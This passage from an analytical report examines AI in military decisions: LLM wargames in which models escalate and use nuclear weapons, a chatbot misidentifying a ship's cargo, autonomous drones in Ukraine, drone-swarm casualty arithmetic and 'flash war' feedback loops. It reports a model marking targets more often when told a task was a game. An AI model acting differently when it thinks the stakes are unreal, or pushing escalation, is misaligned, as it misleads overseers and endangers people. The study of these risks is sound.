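The lowest temperature and the notes on de-escalation each cut violent escalation by more than 80 percent. With no changes, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per simulation, or about six in total across eight countries and ten simulations. The notes on de-escalation reduced this to zero, which is encouraging but not conclusive because there were so few to begin with. Conflicts still grew over the 14 days under every setting, but more slowly. By the last day, the average score was 11.1 without changes and 6.5 with the notes on de-escalation.

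Elbaum and Panter regard a small model with little safety training as a hard test, and expect that more could be achieved with better models. They may be right, but a model that escalates easily might also be unusually easy to talk out of escalating. They also acknowledge a weakness in the score, which does not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a government that gave in to every demand would score very well.

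Lowering the temperature helps only if the model's most likely answer is a peaceful one. If that answer is to attack, a low temperature will make the model more consistently recommend attacking. The models in Jensen's study differed widely even at a temperature of zero.

If 50 added words can cut the score by more than half, a different 50 could presumably raise it, and an officer in a hurry might write them without noticing their effect. Elbaum and Panter call restrictions on using language models in national security "premature". Ten simulations per setting with one small model are too little evidence for that conclusion, but they are a good reason to test instructions before relying on them.

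### From games to real crises

Part of the aggression in these games comes from the way researchers set them up. In one scenario, Payne told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude repeated this as a reason to attack. Payne also described one leader to the models as "unpredictable", and Gemini then called unpredictability a tool. The descriptions probably do not explain everything, because Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns, Claude in 14 percent and GPT-5.2 in none.

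The games also reward force. Every one of Payne's contests had a winner, and most ended with a knockout. Two ended exactly at the deadline, with a nuclear strike that won the game. A real leader who launched nuclear weapons would face retaliation, fallout and the reaction of allies, whereas the game ended before the player had to deal with any of these. This objection most weakens the results about deadlines, but they are still relevant because a real leader whose government is about to fall may also feel that later consequences do not matter.

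A model may also behave differently when the request is real. In the Vals AI tests, GPT-6 Astra marked targets far more often when told the task was a game. A model that launches missiles freely in a simulation might refuse to advise a real officer to do the same. Human players face no real consequences in wargames either, so comparing a model with experts is more informative than looking at the model's score alone. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use very high "by historical standards", but this compares invented crises with real ones. Having experts play the same 21 games would give a fairer comparison.

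Payne also reads the models' written reasoning as evidence for theories of nuclear strategy, including those of Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn. That inference is doubtful because the models have very probably learned from these writers' books and from decades of commentary on them. A model's use of the phrase "escalation ladder" may come from Kahn's own writing, so it is weak evidence that his theory is right.

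Developers replace models before researchers have finished studying them. By November 2026, Vals AI was testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a generation beyond Payne's models. Some tendencies last, and Payne found close parallels with his earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in simpler games, where an older Gemini had been ruthless and older OpenAI models cooperative. Others change quickly, as Claude's and Grok's willingness to mark targets did. Researchers therefore have reason to repeat old tests on new models, and can't rely on the old results instead.

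No public evidence shows that any state lets a language model decide whether to go to war. Saalman's survey of nuclear forces found no such use. China called for human control of "relevant weapon systems" at the United Nations in 2021, and Chinese experts have warned that AI could intensify escalation and lead to nuclear use, according to SIPRI (2026). Official statements do not prove what governments do in secret. States may also have a motive to give up control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat can be more credible when backed by an automated system, because people have less power to call it off.

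### Bad advice and false facts

Governments are closer to using models as advisers. Elbaum and Panter report that developers are already building tools to help senior officials plan for crises and compare courses of action. They imagine a staff officer at U.S. European Command who gives a model data about Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The officer's commander would still choose, but from options the model had suggested.

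The wargames are most relevant when a commander asks a model to list his options. Payne's models never picked any of the eight concessions on their list, so a model asked to write the list might leave concessions out. An experienced commander could notice the omission, because he knows negotiation is possible even if nobody suggests it, but this would be harder with five minutes to decide and a well-written page in front of him.

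False information is harder to detect than one-sided advice. A commander can compare a recommendation with his own experience and values, but he can't tell from his desk what is in a ship's hold. The chatbot misdescribed the Chinese ship's cargo, and people drew a fairly natural conclusion during a war that the United States was fighting partly over nuclear weapons. No published account suggests that the chatbot recommended boarding the ship. A model that always argued for peace could cause the same kind of crisis if it misidentified a cargo.

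McDonnell and colleagues separate technical faults in AI from human problems such as misplaced trust, lost skills and less time to decide. The ship incident involved both. The wargames provide little evidence about the human problems because the models made the decisions, with no officer to accept or reject their answers.

The remedies for escalation would not have helped much with the ship either. A lower temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but those answers can all contain the same wrong identification. Notes on de-escalation might have led a chatbot to suggest hailing the ship first, but they would not have corrected its description of the cargo. An analyst could have reduced the risk of a wrong description by attaching the manifest, marking which statements came from AI and asking a specialist to identify the material.

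Researchers could test these precautions by giving analysts chatbot answers with deliberate errors, then counting how many errors reach the finished report and how many commanders act on them. The wargame studies did not do this. A person familiar with current military policies told CNN that the armed forces have "no real guidance" on how human approval of AI-assisted targeting would protect civilians or friendly troops.

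## Drones that choose their own targets, drone swarms and accidental war

Nobody can approve or veto a drone's targets while it flies without a radio link. In 2026, press reports described Russian and Ukrainian drones that had chosen targets without human approval, and one of the Russian drones killed three civilians. Researchers also fear larger disasters, in which a swarm of such drones kills as many people as a nuclear bomb, or the automated forces of two rival states start fighting before their leaders can stop them.

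### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a forensic team told the New York Times that human operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, but its software had picked the exact target, most likely the propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

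Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas, and contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer's memory was not encrypted, so investigators could see the stored terrain images that let the drone navigate by landmarks. They could also read code that, they said, listed the kinds of object the drone would attack.

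The code is the most important evidence. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna does not prove that a drone chose its target, because the drone could have been following a programmed route. The computer might also have been used only for navigation. Times reporters saw debris from two drones that had failed to explode and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and its account of the code comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. Later coverage, such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), repeats the Times's findings without independently confirming them.

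There is strong evidence that Russia was testing drones of this kind over Zaporizhzhia, and moderate evidence that one of them caused these deaths. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

The software played a smaller part in the deaths than the headlines suggest. People chose to attack a civilian petrol station, and the software at most selected which part of it to hit, so the drone might count as only semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A drone with a human pilot would have endangered the same people. It is also unclear whether this one had recognised a tank, since it hit a wall. Anyone who sends explosives to a petrol station should expect to kill the people there, so the attack looks more like a deliberate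 strike on a civilian site than an accident caused by automation.

Both armies have practical reasons to want such drones. Pilots have become prime targets, and jamming the radio link doesn't stop a drone that can work without one. In earlier models, software took over only for the final approach, after a pilot had selected the target. Some experts told Kramer that weapons should be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell falls without any check on what it will hit. Whether AI protects civilians depends on what the developers train the drone to find. For example, if they train it to find propane tanks, better accuracy makes it more dangerous to people buying petrol.

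Ukraine has tested its own version. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister who oversaw the work, said in July that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing any civilians, according to *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, from the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET.

### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 the magazine New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, about an earlier Ukrainian test. He said that ten quadcopters had flown to the front line and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they searched an area and attacked whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The test reportedly took place around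 mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine.

The evidence that the drones killed anyone is weak. They sent back no video. According to UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, pilots later flew other drones over the area, found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers and concluded that the quadcopters had killed them. There was heavy fighting in Chasiv Yar, so something else could have killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the reputation of Ukrainian drones.

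Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, which does not rule out a single experiment elsewhere. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine officially fields no system that can choose and attack targets without a person. Fedorov's remarks about Crimea make that position less credible, but they do not support a claim about 2024.

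Small Wars Journal also writes that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. But Maas and colleagues cite an earlier report, published by the United Nations in 2021, suggesting that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya without human control. That case is also uncertain. Such claims are hard to settle because a drone without a data link may leave no operator's log or video. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia could learn what they did only because some drones failed to explode and had unencrypted memory.

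If Kokhanovskyy described them correctly, the quadcopters' instructions were more dangerous than those of the Zaporizhzhia drone. A machine that attacks everything in an area will attack surrendering soldiers, medics and civilians who have stayed behind, and it could also attack its own side. The commander can reduce these risks only before launch, by choosing a place and time where he expects only the enemy to be present.

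### A runaway boat in California

An accident during a U.S. Navy test is better documented but less relevant to autonomous weapons. A support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine came on. The vessel accelerated past the boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* dates the accident to 23 June 2025, although it sometimes appears alongside the drone cases of 2026.

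A Navy spokesperson confirmed the incident and said the vessel had received "an inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. A Reuters report carried in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China* cites an unnamed source with direct knowledge who blames software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's control software.

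Reuters also obtained videos of a second accident, which happened a few weeks later. One drone boat had stalled, and officials were trying to fix a software glitch when another drone boat struck its side, jumped over the deck and landed in the water beyond. The two boats came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea. Two people told Reuters that the Pentagon then paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software.

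In these accidents, software from different companies failed to work together in a test that a single navy had planned. In a war, two hostile navies' machines would meet without anyone having tested them together. Neither boat was choosing a target, so the accidents are not evidence of how well a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian.

### How many drones for a given number of deaths

Some campaigners against autonomous weapons describe swarms of small armed drones as a weapon of mass destruction. The number of drones needed to kill *D* people depends on *p*, the share that get through, and *k*, the average number of people killed by each one that does:

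drones needed = *D* ÷ (*p* × *k*)

Maas and colleagues report an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. He assumed that each drone costs $100, that half of them get through, and that each one that gets through kills one person. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones, which would cost $20 million. He doubled this to $40 million to allow for a delivery system. The table starts with his figures, then changes them to show how much the estimate depends on the assumptions.

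| Assumptions | Deaths | Cost per drone | Share that get through | Deaths per drone that gets through | Drones needed | Cost with delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's | 100,000 | $100 | 50% | 1 | 200,000 | $40 million |
| Aguirre's, for a larger attack | 1 million | $100 | 50% | 1 | 2 million | $400 million |
| A more expensive drone | 1 million | $1,000 | 50% | 1 | 2 million | $4 billion |
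| The same drone against a defended, sheltering population | 1 million | $1,000 | 20% | 0.5 | 10 million | $20 billion |

A price of $100 looks too low for now, because the computer in the Russian drones alone costs several times that. The death rates are harder to judge. If one of the six drones over Zaporizhzhia killed three people, that is one death for every two drones, the same as Aguirre's rate. But Russia had been sending such drones at the city in waves since May, and this is the only attack that Kramer links to deaths. Including the others would lower the rate by an unknown amount.

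The wider war offers a rough check. Ukraine's government said the country made more than two million drones of all kinds in 2024. Even if drones had killed 200,000 people that year, probably more than all weapons killed on both sides, the rate would have been about one death for every ten drones. The last row of the table uses that rate. Soldiers in trenches with jammers are harder to kill than people in an unprepared city, though many of those people would take shelter after the first wave.

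Autonomy matters in this calculation because it removes the need for pilots. A pilot who needs 20 minutes per flight can fly 12 drones in a four-hour evening, so an attack with 200,000 drones in that time would need almost 17,000 trained pilots and as many working radio links. With autonomous drones, a much smaller group could launch the same attack, limited mainly by how fast it could load and release them.

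### Doubts about swarms

Maas and colleagues doubt that swarms alone could kill a million people, partly because states already have weapons that can kill that many. They cite estimates of $48.5 million for an American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads, and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. Aguirre's swarm costs about the same, so a nuclear power would gain little by switching to it. The swarm is attractive because it needs no plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments control closely.

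Supply was another reason for doubt. In 2019 the defence publisher Janes expected militaries to buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, although consumers bought around five million drones in 2020 alone. Maas and colleagues accepted that an attack on a catastrophic scale could become possible if all commercial production switched to weapons. The war in Ukraine has since greatly weakened the objection about supply, because one country at war made more drones in a year than the second and third rows of the table require. However, most of those drones needed a pilot, and many were unarmed.

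The tiny drones in some fictional scenarios have little power, range or room for explosives. Larger ones can carry enough to kill but are easier to detect and shoot down. An attacker would also have to store, transport and launch millions of them without a rival noticing. Maas and colleagues think a terrorist group would struggle to prepare such an attack in secret, even if it could afford one.

They also suggest replies to their own doubts. A drone could carry a weapon that kills dozens or thousands of people, though the supply of those weapons would then be the limit. States might build far more drones if they expected a war against an equally powerful opponent, and in 2020 the U.S. Navy was already discussing how to deal with "super swarms" of up to a million drones. Mass production could lower the price. Alexey Turchin, a researcher on catastrophic risks, thinks that unit costs might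 have to fall below $1 before swarms became a global catastrophic risk, and that defences against drones would also have to lag behind.

Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, compares the potential harm from a drone swarm with that of the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and thinks a swarm is unlikely to match most larger nuclear weapons. His comparison is a reasonable upper estimate for a single attack. Cost and production no longer seem to rule out deaths in the hundreds of thousands. Killing a million people would probably take a long campaign by a state that was winning, and such a state could do much of the killing with ordinary bombs.

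Maas and colleagues do not rule out some cases. A swarm could spread a chemical or biological agent, attack nuclear power stations, or help a government kill or terrorise part of its own population. The last deserves the most attention, because a ruler with drones does not need thousands of soldiers willing to fire on civilians. But nearly all these attacks would be deliberate. An accident on the same scale would require a command error, a hacker or a software fault to release a swarm that someone had already built and loaded.

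### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropists, argues that the debate over "killer robots" neglects the larger danger that autonomous weapons, which it calls a "threat multiplier", could make war between great powers more likely through speed, complexity and automation bias. Scharre calls an extreme version of this a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people can intervene. He takes the name and the model from the "flash crash" on American financial markets.

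At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the American stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, its program was set to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size had taken more than five hours.

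High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, largely to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster. The contract's price fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

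At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Prices of individual shares remained erratic for some minutes, and some shares sold for a cent or for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below their pre-crash levels.

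The harm came from the way the programs interacted in a market where traders were already nervous about Greek debt. No program had to malfunction. The seller's program followed its instructions, and the high-frequency traders' programs limited their owners' risk. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to misleading other traders' programs with large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. Researchers disagree about how much he contributed to it.

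### Feedback between rival machines

A smaller case makes the arithmetic of feedback easier to follow. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were asking millions of dollars for a book about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. The other seller's software set its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's, perhaps because that seller did not own a copy and would have had to buy one. Each round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.268. At that rate, a price of $100 would reach the peak of $23.7 million in about 52 rounds.

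The same reasoning can describe two armed forces. If one side's machines answer each attack with *a* times as much force, and the other side's with *b* times as much, force is multiplied by *a* × *b* in each round. Fighting dies down if the product is below one and grows if it is above one. If the product is 1.268, the force grows almost elevenfold in ten rounds, which takes less than two minutes if each round lasts ten seconds. If each round takes a day because two governments have to meet, they have ten days to choose a smaller response.

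Each side can test its own machines, but the outcome of an encounter depends on how both sides' machines interact. Armies keep their rules for opening fire secret because an enemy who knew them could exploit them, so neither side can calculate the outcome in advance. One side might also deliberately provoke the other's machines, much as Sarao misled the trading programs.

Suppose two navies' drone boats patrol the same strait. One boat is programmed to fire on any vessel that comes within 500 metres, and it hits a boat from the other navy that has drifted inside that distance after its engine failed. The other boats in the damaged boat's group are programmed to attack anything that fires on one of them, and both navies' boats call in armed drones from nearby ships. By the time an officer on shore receives the first alarm, dozens of machines are shooting. If they have already killed sailors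 on a crewed ship from the officer's navy, the officer's government has to decide how to respond.

A flash war between physical weapons cannot keep growing at the same rate for long, because weapons run out and take time to arrive. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour takes 40 minutes to travel 100 kilometres, which is long enough for several telephone calls. Such a war is therefore most plausible where rival forces already operate close together, and the first burst would probably stay local. Cyber weapons, however, can copy themselves, as NotPetya did, and reach distant targets within seconds.

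### Why war has no circuit breaker

The Chicago safeguard worked because the exchange had authority over every trader and could stop them all at once. After 2010, regulators extended such "circuit breakers" to individual shares. Scharre's main worry about the comparison is that war has no authority that could make both sides pause. If only one navy switched off its machines, its ships would be exposed to the enemy's. The sinking of a ship also cannot be undone, whereas exchanges could cancel the worst trades the next morning.

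Armed forces can build partial substitutes into their own weapons, such as a limit on how many shots a machine may fire before waiting for a person. This lowers *a* or *b* without the rival's consent. It also weakens the response if the attack is real, and commanders under pressure may remove the limit, as Patriot crews moved to automatic mode when Scuds left them too little time. According to a forecast in Small Wars Journal, states will put the same pressure on each other, because if one side fields swarms that attack without approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences.

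The comparison with markets helps explain how automated forces could escalate a conflict by accident, but not how likely that is. High-frequency traders make billions of trades with each other, so even rare combinations of events eventually occur. Rival automated forces have met far less often, and their owners have a stronger reason to hold fire than a trader has to stop selling. But if the forces belonged to nuclear powers, a local exchange of fire could also set off the warning systems and rushed decisions that made the false alarms of 1979 to 1995 so dangerous.

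### RAND's wargame

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested some of these ideas in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020). The game was set in a future where AI and autonomous systems were widespread. Players acted for countries in an East Asian crisis that set the United States and its allies against China. They directed crewed and unmanned forces, and could choose how much their machines did without human approval. In the language-model simulations, by contrast, the models made the national decisions.

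The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Machines on autonomous settings used force in situations their owners had not foreseen, and where they did not want it used. This is close to the start of a flash war, although it happened in a game, among players already in a confrontation.

Players also signalled that they were serious by switching their forces to a more autonomous mode, much as a government might put troops on alert. Such a signal may deter an opponent, but it does so by making an accident more likely, and it can fail if the opponent cannot tell which mode the machines are in.

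Wong and colleagues found that crewed forces may deter an attack better than unmanned ones, probably because an attacker who kills soldiers can expect a stronger response. They also judged that machines would be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. For example, a captain who sees a rival ship turn away may decide to let it go, but a program will do so only if its designers anticipated that situation and the sensors recorded the turn correctly.

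The report describes itself as exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often such escalation would occur. The automated weapons existed only in the scenario, so people had to decide how the weapons would react, and different assumptions could have produced a calmer result. The game is better evidence of how players might use autonomy than of how real machines would behave. For example, the players thought of using a weapon's automatic mode to show resolve, a purpose few weapon designers would list.

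### Losing a drone instead of a pilot

The opposing argument is that countries respond with more restraint to the loss of an aircraft if it has no crew. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared air strikes but called them off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, and the United States protested and released a video of the encounter.

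These cases fit experimental evidence. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had players respond to similar crises in which they lost either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players who lost a drone retaliated less severely. Using machines can therefore limit escalation, because a government can accept losing one without having to explain to a dead crew member's family why it did nothing.

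The buffer may also lead governments to take more risks. A government that would not send a pilot close to a rival's coast may send a drone, and the rival may be more willing to shoot at it. If drones halve the chance that each encounter escalates but triple the number of encounters, the total risk of escalation rises by half. The buffer also does not protect anyone when an autonomous machine hits a crewed ship or an airliner. The danger would be lowest if people made the decisions while machines took the risks, and highest if machines decided to fire on people.

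### Whether wars start by accident

Historians have long doubted that accidents cause wars. Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that governments choose to fight, even if they misjudge how long and bloody the war will be. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 for cases in which one side attacked mainly because it feared an imminent attack, as might happen after a false warning. He found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967.

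Even serious accidents between hostile states have usually ended without war. Iran did not go to war with the United States over the airliner that USS Vincennes shot down. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons. The missile killed nobody, and Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation. India later dismissed three air force officers. Pakistani leaders had time to notice that a single missile that did not explode did not look like the start of an attack.

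The Gulf of Tonkin incident comes closer to an accidental war. On 4 August 1964 the crews of two American destroyers off North Vietnam reported a torpedo attack, relying largely on radar and sonar. Within hours the American commander at the scene expressed doubts and suggested that weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports. President Johnson ordered air strikes the same day, and Congress soon authorised him to use force. A historian at the National Security Agency later concluded that there had been no attack. But the war did not widen purely by accident. Johnson's officials had drafted a resolution for Congress months earlier, and the false reports gave them an occasion for a policy they were already considering.

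Defenders of this view also point out that commanders want forces that attack and stop when ordered, so they dislike weapons they cannot control. A machine that started its own battles would ruin their plans. Leaders who saw their drones open fire by mistake would presumably try to stop them, although such a precaution can backfire, as putting Patriot launchers on standby did in 2003.

The historical record is strong evidence that one stray shot is not enough to cause a war. It is weaker evidence about a flash war, because people made the decisions after each of the past accidents. Pakistan's government had to interpret only one missile, but after two minutes of fighting between automated fleets, a government might have to interpret several sunk ships, with little idea who fired first and no confidence that its own machines had stopped. Its leaders could still choose restraint, but that would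 be much harder than it was after the loss of one unmanned aircraft.

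## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares twelve events in date order. It leaves out the wargames and the drone attack in Zaporizhzhia, where the machine may have done what its operators wanted.

| Case | What the machine did | Who made the last decision | Time available | The error | What stopped it or failed to | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | Displayed a simulated attack as real | Duty officers | Minutes | Test data on live screens | Satellites and radars showed no launches | None |
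| NORAD, June 1980 | Sent out false missile counts | Duty officers | Minutes | Faulty chip | Sensor data contradicted the counts | None |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Reported five missiles | Petrov and his superiors | Minutes | Probably sunlight on clouds | Petrov's doubts; radars detected nothing | None |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Tracked an airliner correctly but displayed a misleading IFF code | Captain | 3 min 40 s | Crew took a climbing airliner for a descending fighter | One officer's warning did not stop the attack | 290 dead |
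| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Looked for a Scud in the wrong place | Nobody | Two weeks for the Army, none for the crew | Clock rounding | New software arrived a day late | 28 dead |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Detected a real rocket | Yeltsin and his commanders | Minutes | Launch notice did not reach the radar crews | Further tracking | None |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Labelled a jet as a missile | Battery crew | About 1 min | Broad criteria, no IFF reply | Crew had no second source | 2 dead |
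| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Reported a missile that did not exist, then fired | Command post officer, probably unaware that his order would fire | Seconds | False missile track | Standby setting backfired | 1 dead |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Spread by itself | The attackers, at release | None after release | Spread far beyond Ukraine | Victims disconnected too late | Billions of dollars |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Failed to mark friendly jets | Captain | Minutes | Crew took jets for missiles | Group staff reacted too late | One jet lost, no deaths |
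| Minab, 2026 | Helped put an old entry on a target list | Commanders | Years to correct the file | School listed as a naval base | A 2019 note did not reach planners | More than 150 dead |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Misidentified a cargo | Officials planning the boarding | Unknown | False report of nuclear parts | Officials re-examined the report | None |

In nine of the twelve cases, people knowingly decided whether to act on the machine's output. Five of those nine ended without harm, and in each of those five, people had or obtained information that the error had not affected. In the other four, such information was missing, or somebody had it but it did not change the decision in time. More time did not guarantee a better result. The Minab file was wrong for years, while NORAD's officers rejected the false missile counts within minutes.

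### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts affect each other in ways operators cannot foresee (complexity), and trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene (tight coupling). A tightly coupled system needs central control so that everyone reacts quickly, but a complex system needs people on the spot who understand the fault and are free to improvise. Perrow thought no organisation could fully satisfy both needs.

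The false alarm of November 1979 fits this theory well. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes two coincidences behind it. The simulated data entered NORAD's system during a momentary circuit failure at a ground station. The last genuine block of messages was numbered 001 and the first simulated block was numbered 002, so the false data would have looked like a continuation of the real stream.

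The F/A-18 shootdown also fits, because a false track, an automatic mode and a safety precaution combined in a way nobody had planned for. But it was more foreseeable than it looks. CNA (2018), an American military research organisation, points out that an early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly. The Patriot system tracked it as unknown and did not connect the two reports. Planners had not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the operator did not check the track data before giving his order. Any of these failures could have been avoided without making the system less complex.

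Perrow's theory does not explain Dhahran, where a single arithmetic error had a predictable effect, or Minab, where staff had years to correct a simple mistake. It is also hard to refute, since it predicts that accidents will happen but not when or how often. The four nuclear false alarms neither confirm nor contradict it. The warning systems were complex, but they were not tightly coupled to the weapons, because people had to decide whether to launch.

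### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers, including Todd LaPorte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, such as the crews of American nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. They concluded that an organisation can prevent most accidents if it listens to experienced people whatever their rank, learns from small failures, and lets the people closest to a problem take charge in an emergency.

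Gettysburg is close to a textbook example of what happens without these habits. Military Times reported that the Navy's investigators found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The setting is awkward for the theory because the cruiser was guarding an aircraft carrier, and much of the research was done on carriers. However, the cruiser had hardly worked with that carrier in the previous weeks. Reliability may be a property of a particular team that has practised together, rather than of a navy or a class of ship.

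Some evidence suggests that organisations can deliberately reduce their errors. After an incident at Bala Balouk in Afghanistan killed at least 26 civilians in May 2009, the new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, changed how international forces planned their operations. They placed snipers in advance so that soldiers would need to call for bombs less often, and studied normal daily life in an area before judging anyone's behaviour suspicious. CNA found that civilian casualties caused by these forces then fell, with no apparent harm to the mission or the troops, though other changes in the war may have helped. American forces in Iraq had made similar changes in 2005 but had not passed the lessons on.

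The Tornado is the clearest exception, because even an excellent crew would have struggled to find the mistake in one minute. The theory is also partly circular, because after an accident an investigator can nearly always find a habit that the organisation lacked.

### Ding's account of software development

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that people who apply these theories to military software begin their analysis too late, after a force has started using a system. He traces accidents to how the force bought and designed the system.

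The American military has typically developed software using a "waterfall" model. Officials and a contractor write down all the requirements first, then the contractor designs, builds and tests the system. The people who will operate it mostly see it near the end. Ding expects this to produce confusing displays, dangers that go unnoticed because designers do not know how crews will really use the system, and known flaws that have become too expensive to fix. According to a study of military aviation accidents that he cites, 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions were made in the concept stage.

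Ding tests this on four cases by looking for evidence that only his theory would predict, such as a known flaw from development that did not add complexity and that more training could not have removed. He also checks whether the development process produced the complexity or poor preparation that would be the cause under the other theories.

**Vincennes.** Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, told Ding that he had pushed in the 1970s for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Admiral Crowe asked the Navy to consider something similar after the shootdown. Jaffe's managers had some good objections, including limited screen space and doubts about whether the radar could support the calculation. They also said that the Navy had never requested it. By Jaffe's account, the Navy's entire review of the software requirements was one meeting of a few hours.

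Before the 2003 Iraq war, testers had found that the Patriot missile system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operator training. This failure explains the Tornado shootdown better than either rival theory does. Ding concedes that the F/A-18 shootdown is more like a normal accident.

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its captain had put the navigation system into a backup mode that let crew members at different stations take over the steering, and they lost track of who controlled what. They steered by touch screen, without physical throttles. The Navy had modernised the system without consulting its own experts on how people use machines, and crews it surveyed afterwards overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.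 Ding also mentions tired and undertrained sailors, so the case supports the high-reliability researchers too. But the captain's decision to work around the normal mode made the accident more likely, and those researchers value that kind of freedom.

In August 2021 the U.S. Air Force scheduled evacuation flights from Kabul with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which builds programs in short cycles with constant advice from users. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the programmers made a series of repairs within 12 hours.

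Ding has good evidence that particular design decisions made particular errors easier, but less that the waterfall model causes accidents in general. If most American military software was developed this way, most accidents would involve such software even if the model did no harm, and many systems that never had an accident would have been developed the same way. Kabul, his only case of the alternative, was a single mission in which a failure could have left an aircraft without a refuelling plane but would not have fired a missile. Ding accepts that continuous changes may be unsuitable for nuclear command.

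He also overstates his case on Dhahran when he writes that a better organisational culture could not have prevented the failure. The Army did not make full use of the Israeli warning, and the high-reliability researchers recommend learning from small failures of that kind.

His theory explains little about the Norwegian rocket, where a message did not reach its intended recipients, or the Chinese ship, where an analyst put an unchecked chatbot answer into an official format. It explains the unconnected databases in the Minab case, but not the decision to leave civilian harm specialists out of the planning. None of the three theories explains the NotPetya attack itself, because NotPetya was released deliberately. Perrow's theory does help explain why so many tightly connected companies were hit at once.

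### Errors with little automation

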